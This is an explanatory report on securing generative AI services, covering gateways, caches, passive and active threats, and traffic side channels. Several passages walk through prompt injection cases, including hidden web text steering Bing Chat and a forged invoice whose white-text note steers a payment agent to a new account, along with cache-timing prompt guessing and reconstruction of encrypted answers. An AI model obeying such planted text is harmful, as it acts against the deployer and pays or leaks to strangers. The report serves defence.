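# Protecting generative AI services from passive threats and active attacks, in proportion to the harm they could do

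## How a generative AI service works and what can be compromised

A generative AI service is a product that uses a generative model to answer people's questions or act for them. A generative model is a program that produces text, images or computer code in reply to a request. Examples of these services include the chatbot on an airline's website and a program that reads and files a company's post. The deployer is the organisation that puts the service into use and decides what data and tools it can reach. It has usually built only a small part of the service. Most of these services use a large language model, which is a generative model that works with text. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical system as a set of interfaces, databases and processing modules with a model among them. A weakness in any of these parts makes the service vulnerable.

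To protect a service, a deployer has to know who can read or change what passes through it, and what the service could do if someone did. The answers vary a lot between services, so examples help.

### Three example services

A museum offers visitors a guide on their phones. The guide can search the exhibition texts, opening hours and ticket prices, all of which the museum has already published. It has no visitor accounts or link to the ticket office, and it cannot do anything except reply. Anyone may use it.

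A clinic gives its doctors and nurses an assistant that searches patient records and drafts summaries and letters. Staff log in to use it. The assistant can read every record the user is allowed to open, including letters from other hospitals, but it cannot change records or send anything. A clinician checks each draft.

A company's accounts department uses an agent, which is a model that can use tools to take actions. The agent opens the invoices that suppliers send by email, compares them with the purchase orders and bank details in the accounting system, and pays the ones that match. As first set up, it does this without a person approving each payment. Anyone who knows the email address can send it a document.

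### The path of a request

Suppose a doctor asks the clinic assistant whether a patient has ever reacted badly to penicillin. The question starts as plain text on the doctor's computer, where the doctor, anyone else at the keyboard and any malicious program on the machine can read or change it. The browser then sends it over an encrypted connection. The encryption stops the companies that run the network from reading or changing the question, but they can still see when messages pass and how large they are.

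The connection ends at the application, the deployer's own program. The application puts the question into a prompt, which is the whole text that goes to the model. It first adds the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions ("answer only from the record, and say so if the record is silent"), and then the conversation so far and a description of any tools. It also adds passages from the retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents, in this case the patient's notes. It has to select these passages because a long medical history may not fit in the model's context window, which is the number of tokens (short words or pieces of words) the model can take in at once.

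The doctor has typed a dozen words, but the prompt may run to several thousand. The clinic's administrators can read and change all of it. People with no access to the application can also change it if their writing ends up in the retrieval store, as when the clinic scans a specialist's letter. The system prompt is also an unsafe place for secrets. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise designers to assume that users may extract it.

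A gateway may sit between the application and the model, passing requests on to one of several companies that run models. Deployers use gateways because one account gives them many models, often at a lower price. The application's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the upstream company. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway checks the customer's credential, picks one of its own accounts with an upstream company, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. The gateway holds the prompt, the tool descriptions, any passwords in the text and later the answer, all in readable form. It can change any of them, and the application cannot tell from the reply whether it has.

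It is hard to establish from outside how far gateways use this freedom. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent identical requests to the official services for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and to 20 gateways that resell them. Five gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. The gateways may have added text to the prompt, or the difference may be an accounting matter; the researchers could not tell, because customers cannot see what a gateway sends upstream. Four gateways returned requests to use a tool although the researchers had switched tools off, but none did so in a second round 11 to 18 days later. The team screened 3,332 responses and confirmed no inserted content. This is weak reassurance, because the sample was not random and the requests were harmless. A survey of 428 gateways by Liu and colleagues,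 cited in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), found nine that inserted malicious tool requests into answers.

Programs other than a gateway may also handle the request. *AEX* (2026) lists some that add default settings or policy text to the prompt, and others that copy the traffic for auditing. When several intermediaries handle a request, a fault in the answer may not show which one caused it.

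The inference host is the company whose computers run the model. The last encrypted connection ends there, and the host's operators can ordinarily read every prompt and answer, alter them, or run a different model from the one the customer ordered. The host's serving engine, the software that feeds the model, splits the prompt into tokens and computes for each one a set of numbers, called keys and values, that the model uses when processing later tokens. To avoid repeating this work, the engine keeps the results in a cache. If a new prompt opens with the same text as an earlier one, the engine reuses the stored numbers and computes only the rest. Every prompt from the clinic, for example, opens with the same system prompt. Deployers have good reason to want the cache. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, cites early tests in which it made graphics processors 1.5 to 10 times faster, and OpenAI took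 90% off the price of reused tokens for its GPT-5 models. Most inference hosts keep each customer organisation's cache separate. But a gateway that sends all its customers' requests under a single credential looks to the host like one customer, and Fahey found that the gateway's customers can end up sharing a cache.

The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a model provider produces by training. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The engine picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model provider and the inference host are often the same company. When they are different companies, the provider never sees the clinic's prompts, though its training has shaped every answer.

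The system prompt, the doctor's question and the specialist's letter reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, which matters more for security than any other feature of this step. Markers can show where each part begins, and training can teach the model to give more weight to the deployer's instructions, but nothing in the computation prevents the model from following a sentence in the letter as an instruction.

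The answer returns through the same intermediaries as the prompt, and each of them can alter it too. Instead of an answer, a model with tools can return a tool call, a structured line that names a tool and the values to use with it, such as a search of the records for a certain patient number. The application carries out the call with its own permissions, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model again. An agent may repeat this loop many times in a single task. Anyone who can change a tool call on the way back can therefore act with the agent's authority. Xie and colleagues describe a programming agent, where one altered command lets an attacker run code on the developer's machine. With the invoice agent, the attacker would change an account number.

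The application may log conversations so that its developers can trace faults, and a gateway or an inference host may log them for billing or to detect abuse. Anyone who can open those logs can read what the doctor asked without intercepting the request in transit. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include such insiders in their list of attackers, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* (2023) recommend that organisations using generative AI keep prompts only when required.

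### Who controls which part

A deployer can rent a model through an API (an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) or obtain a model's weights and run them itself. This choice determines which party controls several parts of the service.

| Part of the service | Model rented through an API | Deployer runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| The question | User | User |
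| System prompt, tools and their permissions | Deployer | Deployer |
| Retrieval store | Deployer, sharing control with the platform if the platform holds or searches the documents | Deployer |
| Serving engine, cache and the engine's logs | Inference host | Deployer |
| Physical machines | Inference host or its cloud supplier | Deployer, or the cloud company it rents them from |
| Weights and the behaviour trained into them | Model provider | Model provider at first; the deployer chooses the version and may train it further |

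If the clinic ran the model itself, patients' notes would no longer pass through the gateway or the outside inference host, so two fewer companies could read them. The model provider's influence would remain. A deployer can test and retrain the weights, but it cannot simply inspect them to see what training put there. If the clinic rents its machines, the cloud company also keeps control of the hardware.

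The clinic would also take on the work of deciding who may send requests to the server. According to Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, self-run model servers often do not check who is sending requests. They use predictable ports and return the name of their model to anyone who queries them. A vendor has a commercial interest in such findings, but a deployer can easily test this one on its own server.

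At the other end, a deployer buys a finished product and switches it on. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts uses of generative AI into five scopes, from the least ownership of the model and its data to the most. In the first two, AWS shows the customer controlling only its own data. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products because these require the least expertise in designing and securing a complex system. Microsoft sells such products, but its reasoning holds for an organisation with no security staff. However, the customer cannot inspect or repair the parts it does not control.

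A company may hold several of these roles at once. OpenAI trains models, runs them for other organisations, and deploys ChatGPT itself. A promise that a company makes in one role may not bind it in another, which is one reason why contracts and privacy promises need careful reading.

### Compromise, misuse and error

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a threat as a potential for violation of security, which may come from a person's intent or from an accident such as a fire or a mistake. A vulnerability is a flaw or weakness in a system's design, construction or operation that someone could exploit. An attack is an intentional attempt to get around a system's protection. Some attacks only gather information, while others interfere with the system. Safeguards are the measures that protect the system, including rules for staff and locks on doors as well as software.

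Suppose a former employee's password still opens the server where the clinic keeps its conversation logs. The working password is a vulnerability, and the possibility that the former employee will use it is a threat. Logging in and copying the files is an attack. The clinic has suffered a compromise once someone with no right to the files can open them. A routine that cancels passwords on an employee's last day would have been a safeguard.

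Definitions of *compromise* vary. Shirey limits the word to the exposure of a system to unauthorised access. The definitions collected in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also cover modification, destruction and loss, whether or not anyone intended them. Because a generative AI service can act, its compromise here means a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or of the deployer's control over what it does. The clinic loses confidentiality when patients' notes leak. The museum loses integrity if somebody rewrites the exhibition texts that its guide draws on, and availability if a flood of requests shuts visitors out. The company loses control of its agent if a forged invoice leads it to pay a stranger, even if nobody has stolen a file or broken a machine.

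The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), published by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes a typical compromise. An attacker uses prompt injection, which means getting a model to treat the attacker's text as instructions, to make a customer service chatbot reveal personal data from a database behind it. The framework divides responsibility by layer. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting it, and the platform for keeping its customers' systems separate. The application's developer is responsible for the missing checks on what the chatbot could fetch, and the deploying organisation for having decided which data it could reach. The developer and the deploying organisation could have prevented the leak even if the model followed every injected instruction.

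A generative AI service can be compromised without an attacker. Moia and colleagues mention a fault in open-source software that ChatGPT depended on, which exposed the names, email addresses and payment details of active users.

A generative AI service can also fail through ordinary error, without being compromised. An airline's chatbot gave a customer information about bereavement fares that contradicted the airline's policy, and a Canadian ruling required the airline to pay him $812.02. No outsider had gained access to anything, so a safeguard against intruders would not have helped, though better testing might have.

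Shirey defines misuse as the intentional use of a system by authorised users for unauthorised purposes. For example, a customer got a car dealership's website chatbot to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. He was entitled to use the chatbot, and he obtained only a sentence in a chat window. Whether such misuse becomes a compromise depends on what the service can access. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot may be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. If the dealer had connected its chatbot to the system that issues sales contracts, the same messages would have given the customer control over the dealer's prices.

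## What makes a threat passive or active

Security engineers have long divided attacks into passive ones, in which the attacker only learns something, and active ones, in which the attacker interferes with the system. According to lecture notes from Rohini College of Engineering and Technology, this division appears in X.800, an international standard on the security of communication networks, and in an earlier edition of the Internet Security Glossary. In the 2007 edition, RFC 4949, Shirey defines an active attack as one that "attempts to alter system resources or affect their operation", and a passive attack as one that attempts to learn or use information from a system without affecting its resources.

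Copying a doctor's question at the gateway is a passive attack. Rewriting the question there, or flooding the museum's guide with requests until visitors cannot use it, is an active attack. Shirey classifies attacks by intent, so sending a forged invoice is an active attack even if the payment agent rejects it.

The glossary predates generative AI, and its term "system resources" is vague when applied to a server that many customers share. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks against the software that runs language models, is more specific. It defines passive attacks as those that infer information without changing the victim's input, the model or the victim's cached keys and values, and active attacks as those that manipulate inputs or the cache. Its passive attacks include measuring the size of encrypted packets and timing a server's answers. Its active attacks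 include prompt injection and inducing faults in the server's memory.

Wang and colleagues' own attack shows that this list of protected things is slightly too short. In one form, the attacker corrupts the table that records which stored data belong to which request, so the attacker's request picks up the victim's data. The victim's input, the model and the stored data stay unchanged. Wang and colleagues still class the attack as active, and rightly, because the attacker has altered something the server relies on. Shirey's broader wording covers this case.

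The same attack shows that threats to confidentiality are not always passive. Moia and colleagues classify threats by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. An active attack can damage any of the three, whereas a passive one can damage only confidentiality.

For a generative AI service, an active attack is a deliberate attempt to change the service's inputs, state, behaviour or availability. A passive threat is a way for someone to learn information from the service without changing its inputs, state or behaviour. The term is "threat" rather than "attack" because information can leak without anyone attacking.

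### Three meanings of "passive"

Most often, "passive" means observing without altering. The observer may read the messages or use traffic analysis, which means inferring information from the visible features of a data flow, even an encrypted one. A network company could do the latter by noting when the clinic's assistant is busy and how long its answers are. Shirey's entry on wiretapping covers reading messages at a node such as a gateway, as well as on the line between two computers.

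Information can also leak by mistake, without an attacker. Suppose the clinic's developers copy conversation logs to a storage bucket (a folder on a cloud company's computers) and accidentally make it readable to anyone who has the address. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for US federal agencies, sorts the sources of threats into adversarial, accidental, structural (such as failing equipment) and environmental (such as floods and power cuts). Its examples of non-adversarial events include an administrator who sets the privileges needed to open a resource too low, as in the bucket example. Shirey calls the result exposure. Software errors can also cause exposure, as with the fault that revealed ChatGPT users' payment details.

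The clinic's logs are exposed before anybody finds the bucket. If a stranger then finds it while scanning the internet for open files, the mistake has led to an adversarial event, which NIST lists separately. Accidents and attacks need separate likelihood estimates. For attacks, NIST recommends considering the attackers' capability, their intent and whom they target. A small clinic might conclude that few people would try to attack it, but its administrators would make mistakes just as often. For accidents, NIST recommends using historical evidence and other data instead.

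*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, uses "passive" in yet another sense. It calls an injection method passive when the attacker plants text somewhere, such as a web page or a code library, and relies on the service to retrieve it, and active when the attacker sends the text to the service, for example by email. In one test, instructions invisible to the person viewing a web page steered Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page from a browser sidebar.

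Under Shirey's definition, both methods are active attacks, because whoever plants the text is trying to affect a system's operation by changing what the model does. Shirey calls this step insertion, which means introducing false data to deceive an authorised party. The attack is still active if the text sits unread for months, or if the victim's own question causes the model to read it. Wang and colleagues also list prompt injection among the active attacks.

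Greshake and colleagues' distinction is still useful to a deployer, because whether a threat is passive or active affects where the attacker leaves traces. Forged invoices reach the payment agent through one mailbox, where a filter can check each message and record its sender. Text on a web page reaches a service only when a user asks something that leads the service to that page. The attacker never contacts the service and does not appear in its logs.

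### Hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply to a bystander who listens in, but harder to apply to people who use the service, work for one of its suppliers or hold a valid key. Every service has to expect ordinary requests that people make in their own name, so it helps to set those aside and ask what else these people are trying to change.

Suppose a customer of an inference host sends guesses at another customer's prompt and times the answers. A quick answer suggests that the guess matched something in a shared cache. Under a strict reading of Shirey's definition, this is an active attack, because each guess occupies a processor and may add an entry to the cache. Wang and colleagues class it as passive, because the victim's input and cached state do not change. Their reading is more useful because every request to a shared server has such effects on the processor and cache. If those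 effects counted, no customer could ever observe the server passively. The attacker is only exploiting a side channel, which is a by-product of computing (here, timing) that reveals protected information. The attack would become active if the attacker deliberately filled the cache to slow down other customers. NIST puts both kinds of behaviour in one entry, on adversaries who share a cloud with their target and either observe its processes or interfere with them.

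Someone may also send a model a very large number of queries and train a copy of it on the answers. The model's weights do not change, and other users get the same service as before, so the copying is passive in its effect. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute such copying to an adversary who can submit many queries and learn from the responses, and they recommend limiting the rate of queries and searching for anomalies. A deployer can use these defences only because the copier has to query the model openly, which leaves a trace. The threat becomes active if a query contains instructions meant to override the deployer's own, for example to make the model print its system prompt, because the attacker is then trying to change the model's behaviour in order to learn something.

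An inference host may promise zero data retention, meaning that it will not store prompts and answers after processing a request, and then keep them anyway. If it keeps them deliberately, its conduct fits Shirey's description of an inside attack, in which someone uses authorised access in a way that the party who granted it did not approve. If it keeps them because a deletion program failed, this is an accidental exposure. The threat is passive in both cases, because nothing changes in what the clinic sends or receives. For the same reason, the clinic cannot tell from outside whether the host is dishonest, careless or keeping its promise. The clinic has suffered a compromise even if none of the host's staff has opened the files, because the host's right to hold the prompts ended once it had answered them.

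A stolen key is the most difficult case. A thief might use a clinic employee's key to read patients' records and change nothing. The reading alone is passive under Shirey's definition. But to log in, the thief has to present the key, deliberately making the service treat a stranger as a member of staff. This is an attempt to change the service's behaviour, so the login is an active attack whatever the thief does afterwards. The interference is more obvious if the key gives access to a rented model, because the key's owner pays for every request. The classification also fits the available defences. The clinic can record logins and cancel the key, but neither measure works against someone who silently copies prompts at a gateway.

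### Whether to prevent or to detect

Textbooks advise defenders to concentrate on preventing passive attacks, because they are hard to detect, and on detecting active attacks and repairing the damage, because those are hard to prevent. The University of Cambridge's *Threats and Protection* also describes passive attacks as harder to detect, but says only that active attacks are "perhaps" harder to prevent. The textbook advice rests on several premises, and generative AI weakens each of them to some degree.

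A passive attacker who records encrypted traffic or copies prompts at a gateway leaves no trace. The usual reason, given in a University of Mosul lecture (2025), is that the attacker alters no data, so messages seem to come and go normally. An attacker who has to query a service to learn from it is more likely to leave one. Guessing another customer's prompt or copying a model takes many requests, and the inference host can look for the pattern. The deployer whose prompt is at risk usually cannot, because it sees only its own traffic. A deployer can sometimes detect a silent reader later by planting a canary token, a unique fake secret whose use shows that someone has read the place where it was stored, but this fails if the reader never uses the secret.

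The maxim also assumes that an outsider is listening in without the sender or the receiver knowing. In a generative AI service, the receiver itself may be the threat. The clinic knows that the gateway and the inference host can read its prompts, and has agreed to this, but it does not know whether they keep, share or study the prompts afterwards.

For this reason, encryption, the standard way to prevent passive attacks, protects less here than it does between two people who trust each other. Even with encryption, network companies can learn a good deal from the size and timing of messages when a service sends its answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Wang and colleagues cite an attack by Weiss and others, who inferred the length of each token from packet sizes and then used language models to reconstruct the text. To prevent passive leaks, a deployer also has to consider what it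 sends, which companies receive it and how long they keep it.

A deployer can often prevent the harm from an active attack even when it cannot prevent the attack. For example, an attacker might persuade a museum's AI guide to pay a stranger, but the guide cannot make payments. Active attacks themselves are supposedly hard to prevent because a system has too many entry points to guard, and prompt injection makes every document the model reads another entry point.

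The premise that active attacks are easy to detect is more doubtful. It is plausible for files, because an engineer can compare a file with a stored copy to see whether anyone has changed it. A newly generated answer has no stored copy, and the same question may produce different wording each time. Wang and colleagues tested how easily an altered answer might pass for a genuine one. In 248 scenarios drawn from patients' messages, they made models answer using cached material from an attacker's request. They counted how often the altered answer recommended a lower level of care than the unaltered one but still seemed to fit the patient's question. Across seven models and five judges, the rate ranged from 5.2% to 41.1%. The judges were language models, and an experienced clinician might have noticed more, but a patient would see only the altered answer.

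Injected text can have effects that are just as hard to notice. Greshake and colleagues found that it may cause a model to summarise search results wrongly or show only some of the sources. Users may miss this because the model sounds as confident as usual.

Detection also helps only if the deployer can still repair the damage. The museum can restore its exhibition texts from a backup, but the company may never recover a payment its agent has made, and it cannot recall an email. Passive threats can also cause irreversible harm. SSH Communications Security's *Threats and Attacks*, part of a software manual, states that active attacks cause the most harm. That may be true of many networks, but it is doubtful for the clinic, which can correct an altered letter before a clinician signs it but cannot undo the disclosure of a patient's medical history to a stranger.

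The labels "passive" and "active" are therefore a poor guide to safeguards on their own. A deployer also needs to know whether an attack would leave a trace that the deployer itself can see, and whether it could undo the damage in time. Unless both are true, it has to rely on prevention, even against an active attack.

### How passive learning prepares an active attack

Attackers often combine passive and active methods. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) lists password sniffing, or picking passwords out of network traffic, as a passive attack, although a stolen password is of little use until the thief logs in with it. NIST's examples of hostile events begin with reconnaissance, including the study of public information about an organisation's staff, systems and business partners. Shirey describes an off-line attack, in which the attacker takes data from the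 target and analyses them on a different system, possibly to prepare a second stage.

An attacker who wants to steal from the company that uses the payment agent could begin without sending the agent anything. Suppliers may name the company as a customer on their websites. The timing of encrypted traffic may show that the agent handles most invoices on Thursday evenings. A log of the agent's conversations would be far more valuable, and the attacker might get one from an open storage bucket or a dishonest employee at a gateway. The log could contain the system prompt, tool descriptions, genuine invoices with their purchase order numbers, and the note the accounts staff write when a supplier changes banks.

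The attacker can use this material to build an imitation of the agent. If the company rents a publicly available model, the attacker can rent the same one. The attacker then writes an invoice that quotes a real purchase order and includes, in white text on a white background, a copy of the staff note with a new account number. If the imitation refuses to pay, the attacker changes the wording and tries again, and none of these attempts appear in the company's logs.

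The active attack begins when the attacker emails the invoice to the company. Without preparation, the attacker would have had to experiment on the real agent, and each failure, such as a wrong order number or an unknown supplier, would have left a rejected invoice for someone in the accounts department to notice. Preparation removes most of these warnings, so the company may see only one suspicious document instead of fifty. The attack may still fail, because the imitation lacks the company's accounting system and a model may respond differently the next time.

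The company could have made the preparation harder by keeping fewer logs and restricting access to them. Even if the attacker has read everything, it can still stop the payment by having its software take account numbers only from the accounting system and by requiring an employee to telephone the supplier before anyone changes a number there. As soon as the company discovers that a log has been open to outsiders, it should cancel any keys in the log, assume that outsiders know what its invoices and staff notes look like, and check every change of bank details since the log became accessible.

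## What outsiders can learn from encrypted traffic and shared caches

Anyone on the clinic's Wi-Fi can record the size and timing of the encrypted packets (the small units in which networks carry data) passing between a doctor's browser and the assistant. Another customer of the same inference host can't see these packets, but may learn something from how quickly the host answers that customer's own requests. Both methods use side channels, and neither requires breaking the encryption or entering the clinic's systems.

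### Why encryption hides the words but not their length

Web services encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. The ciphers that TLS commonly uses turn a text of any length into scrambled data of the same length, and TLS adds a fixed number of bytes. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write this as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is the fixed addition. An observer who knows C can calculate the length of the hidden text. Making every message equally long would prevent this but waste bandwidth. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) accordingly treats such leaks as by-products of efficient design, and not as defects in the encryption.

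Generative AI services leak more information than most services because most of them stream their answers. A long answer can take many seconds, so they send each token, or small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready to let the user start reading. An observer therefore learns the length and time of each piece, instead of one length and one time for the whole answer.

Cloudflare, a network company that runs models and operates a gateway, gives a real example in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. When a model on its servers wrote about Portugal, the token "Port" travelled in a 95-byte packet and "ug" in a 93-byte packet. Each packet therefore had a fixed part of 91 bytes, and the rest was the token's text. Suppose the clinic's assistant uses the same format and answers "She had a mild rash."

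| Token | Characters (with space) | Unprotected packet | Random padding | Padded packet | Batches of three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 3 | 94 | 37 | 131 | |
| had | 4 | 95 | 10 | 105 | |
| a | 2 | 93 | 29 | 122 | 100 |
| mild | 5 | 96 | 2 | 98 | |
| rash | 5 | 96 | 8 | 104 | |
| . | 1 | 92 | 15 | 107 | 102 |
| Total | 20 | 566 | 101 | 667 | 202 |

An observer who subtracts 91 from the size of each unprotected packet gets the lengths 3, 4, 2, 5, 5 and 1. These rule out almost every other sentence, but the observer still can't be certain of the wording, because "She had a sore knee." has the same lengths.

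Padding means adding meaningless characters to each packet. With random padding, the observer can no longer calculate the length of a token. In this example, padding uses 18% more bandwidth and adds no noticeable delay. However, it doesn't change the number of packets, which is still six, or when they are sent.

Batching means waiting for several tokens and sending them together. The observer now sees two packets, containing nine and eleven characters, and far more sentences fit those lengths. Batching saves bandwidth here because three tokens share one fixed part, but the user has to wait longer. If the model takes 50 milliseconds per token, the first words appear after 150 milliseconds instead of 50. With batches of fifty tokens, they would appear after two and a half seconds.

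The format of a batch also affects what an observer can learn. When DeepSeek's API put three tokens in a packet, it repeated 264 bytes of fixed data for each one. From this, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked out in *NetEcho* that an 804-byte packet held three tokens totalling twelve characters.

### Recovering the text of an answer

Recovering a text's wording is much harder than recognising its topic. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sentence missing only two nouns, one of four letters and one of five, which can be completed in nearly 800,000 ways.

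They used language models to choose among the possibilities. One model guessed the first sentence of an answer from its token lengths, and another guessed each later sentence from its lengths and the previous guess. They trained both on sample answers from the assistant they were attacking, because assistants have a recognisable style and repeat stock phrases. They reconstructed 29% of the answers and inferred the topic of 55%. (*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives the figures as 27% and 53%.)

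Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples, but found that accuracy varied greatly across other prompts and models. It also pointed out that an eavesdropper has no original to compare a guess with. The eavesdropper therefore can't tell a nearly perfect reconstruction from a fluent one in which only the conjunctions are right.

The 2024 attack relied on services that sent tokens without padding, one at a time or in predictable groups. Cloudflare responded by padding its streams, and OpenAI's API began to vary the number of tokens in each packet. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), the attack is ineffective against services with such defences.

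Zhang and colleagues set out to recover both the user's question and the answer despite these changes. Their attacker is an ordinary user of the same application, such as a curious colleague, who sends it thousands of questions and records the traffic from each. A program finds the recorded conversations whose traffic most resembles the victim's. Language models then draft a question and an answer that fit the observed lengths, and the attacker sends the drafted question to the service to see whether it produces similar traffic. The experiments used medical questions about ten diseases and legal questions about ten kinds of contract clause. Recovering 1,200 conversations cost $55 in fees and took about 150 hours of computing on the researchers' own graphics processors.

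Like Weiss and colleagues, they counted a recovery as successful if it was at least 50% similar to the original. By this measure, they recovered 78.6% to 100% of the test conversations, depending on the service. These figures make the attack look more effective than it is, because the medical questions followed a template. Before any reconstruction, the retrieved questions already scored 0.943 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With OpenAI's GPT-4o API, the score after three rounds of reconstruction was 0.937.

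The answers show more clearly what the attack adds. For the same API, the character-by-character similarity of the medical answers rose from 0.320 to 0.474, which is still far from a readable copy. For a chatbot that sent single tokens without padding, it reached 0.845. Text recovery is therefore a serious threat when an attacker can see fine-grained lengths and can practise on the same application with similar questions. It is less of a threat to open-ended conversations in services that batch or pad, although the topic may still be recognisable.

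### Recognising a topic, and the problem of false alarms

An attacker who wants to recognise a topic needs only examples of the traffic it produces. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested this on 28 models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and asked every model each version 100 times. They also asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples, to identify the money-laundering conversations by packet sizes and timing, and kept 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

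The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models and 71.2% for Amazon's Nova Lite, the most resistant. Sending tokens in large batches weakened the attack but did not prevent it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, and the score was still 83.5%.

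An eavesdropper might not be able to rely on a classifier that scores well in such a test, because nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering. The topic is rare in ordinary traffic, so false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the conversations on a topic and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100 conversations on the topic and 100 others, it makes 90 correct flags and one false one. If there are a million others instead, it makes 10,000 false flags for the same 90 correct ones, so more than 99% of its flags are wrong.

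McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this second ratio, 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, which had scored 90.1%, even an eavesdropper willing to catch only one target conversation in twenty would have a precision of 1.1%, or about 90 false alarms for each correct flag.

For 17 models, however, McDonald and Bar Or projected a precision of 100% at recalls of 5% to 20%. Their test was too small to establish this. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, and a single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary conversations would produce that drop. "100%" therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a sample of roughly that size, which is weak evidence of how it would perform among hundreds of thousands. McDonald and Bar Or also recommend a conservative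 interpretation.

These odds apply to someone watching a general chatbot for a rare subject. They are less reassuring for the clinic, where every conversation is about a patient and a particular diagnosis might come up in one of every fifty. At that rate, about two in three of the imaginary detector's flags would be correct. An eavesdropper can also observe the same doctor repeatedly, and several flags are stronger evidence than one.

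Zhang and colleagues tested a situation closer to the clinic's. They used classifiers to identify which of ten diseases a conversation was about, so guessing would have been right about 10% of the time.

| Service | Accuracy from the number of tokens arriving together | Accuracy when text lengths are also visible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 73.3% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek's API | 72.6% | 93.7% |
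| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 73.0% |
| A chatbot built on a GPT model | 11.2% | 92.0% |

The test conversations came from the same collection as the training examples. *SkillWatermark* observes that such classifiers depend on the user's prompt resembling one in the training data, and real users' prompts may not resemble any. But accuracy remained high, at 92% for the chatbot and 80% for the API, when Zhang and colleagues increased the number of legal topics from ten to 100 and collected 80,000 unevenly distributed examples for $1,000.

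In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, which would help an attacker who wants to rent the same model to practise on. Using only the traffic of the answers, it also sorted prompts into six broad categories, such as summarising and writing code, with 67.4% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing. The models were small and ran on the researchers' own computers, there were only 60 different prompts, and the classifier was given all the possible categories in advance. The results show that encrypted traffic can leak this information, but not how well an eavesdropper would do against a large commercial service.

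Agents also produce recognisable patterns, because each task involves a different sequence of calls to the model. Given traffic from teams of agents, Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier chose the right task from ten about 85% of the time. When they removed all information about sizes, it was still right 54.0% or 58.7% of the time, depending on how the agents coordinated. Similar tasks are harder to tell apart. *ANT* (2026) tested 13 methods on agents' traffic and found that they often confused scenarios with similar patterns.

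### Why a provider's defence may not reach the user

In the table of diseases, the classifier recognised 73.0% of the medical topics for OpenAI's API, which usually put about two tokens in a packet. It recognised 92.0% for the chatbot built on a GPT model, even though the model's output reached the chatbot in batches, because the application had undone the protection that batching gave.

The inference host pads or batches only the stream it sends to the application. The application then extracts the text and starts a second stream to the user's browser. Zhang and colleagues found that common web frameworks send this second stream token by token, without padding. An eavesdropper on the clinic's Wi-Fi sees only the second stream. The host's defence still helps against someone watching the connection between the application and the host, but that observer sees the clinic's server, not a particular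 doctor's computer.

Padding at a gateway also protects only part of the route. Cloudflare pads every streamed response that passes through its gateway, even if the inference host does not. This protects the connection from the gateway to the customer's application, but the application has to protect the rest of the route.

Zhang and colleagues examined seven kinds of deployment and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. These companies control both the model's server and the page in the user's browser, so they can change the format of the stream at both ends. A deployer that builds its own application has to make these changes itself.

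Published accounts of which providers pad their traffic soon become outdated and do not always agree. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues knew of no company except Cloudflare that said it padded its API traffic. McDonald and Bar Or had warned the providers of all 28 models in June. They report that OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's fix adds a field of random text to streamed responses, and Microsoft copied it. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

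iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, since someone who records packets leaves no trace.

### How well the traffic defences work

Random padding adds little overhead and causes no delay, so a deployer that streams answers has little reason to omit it. On its own, though, it is only a partial defence. In McDonald and Bar Or's test on GPT-4o mini, it reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, states that the attack is no longer a practical risk to its Azure service. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible for rare topics, where a small loss of accuracy can produce many more false alarms.

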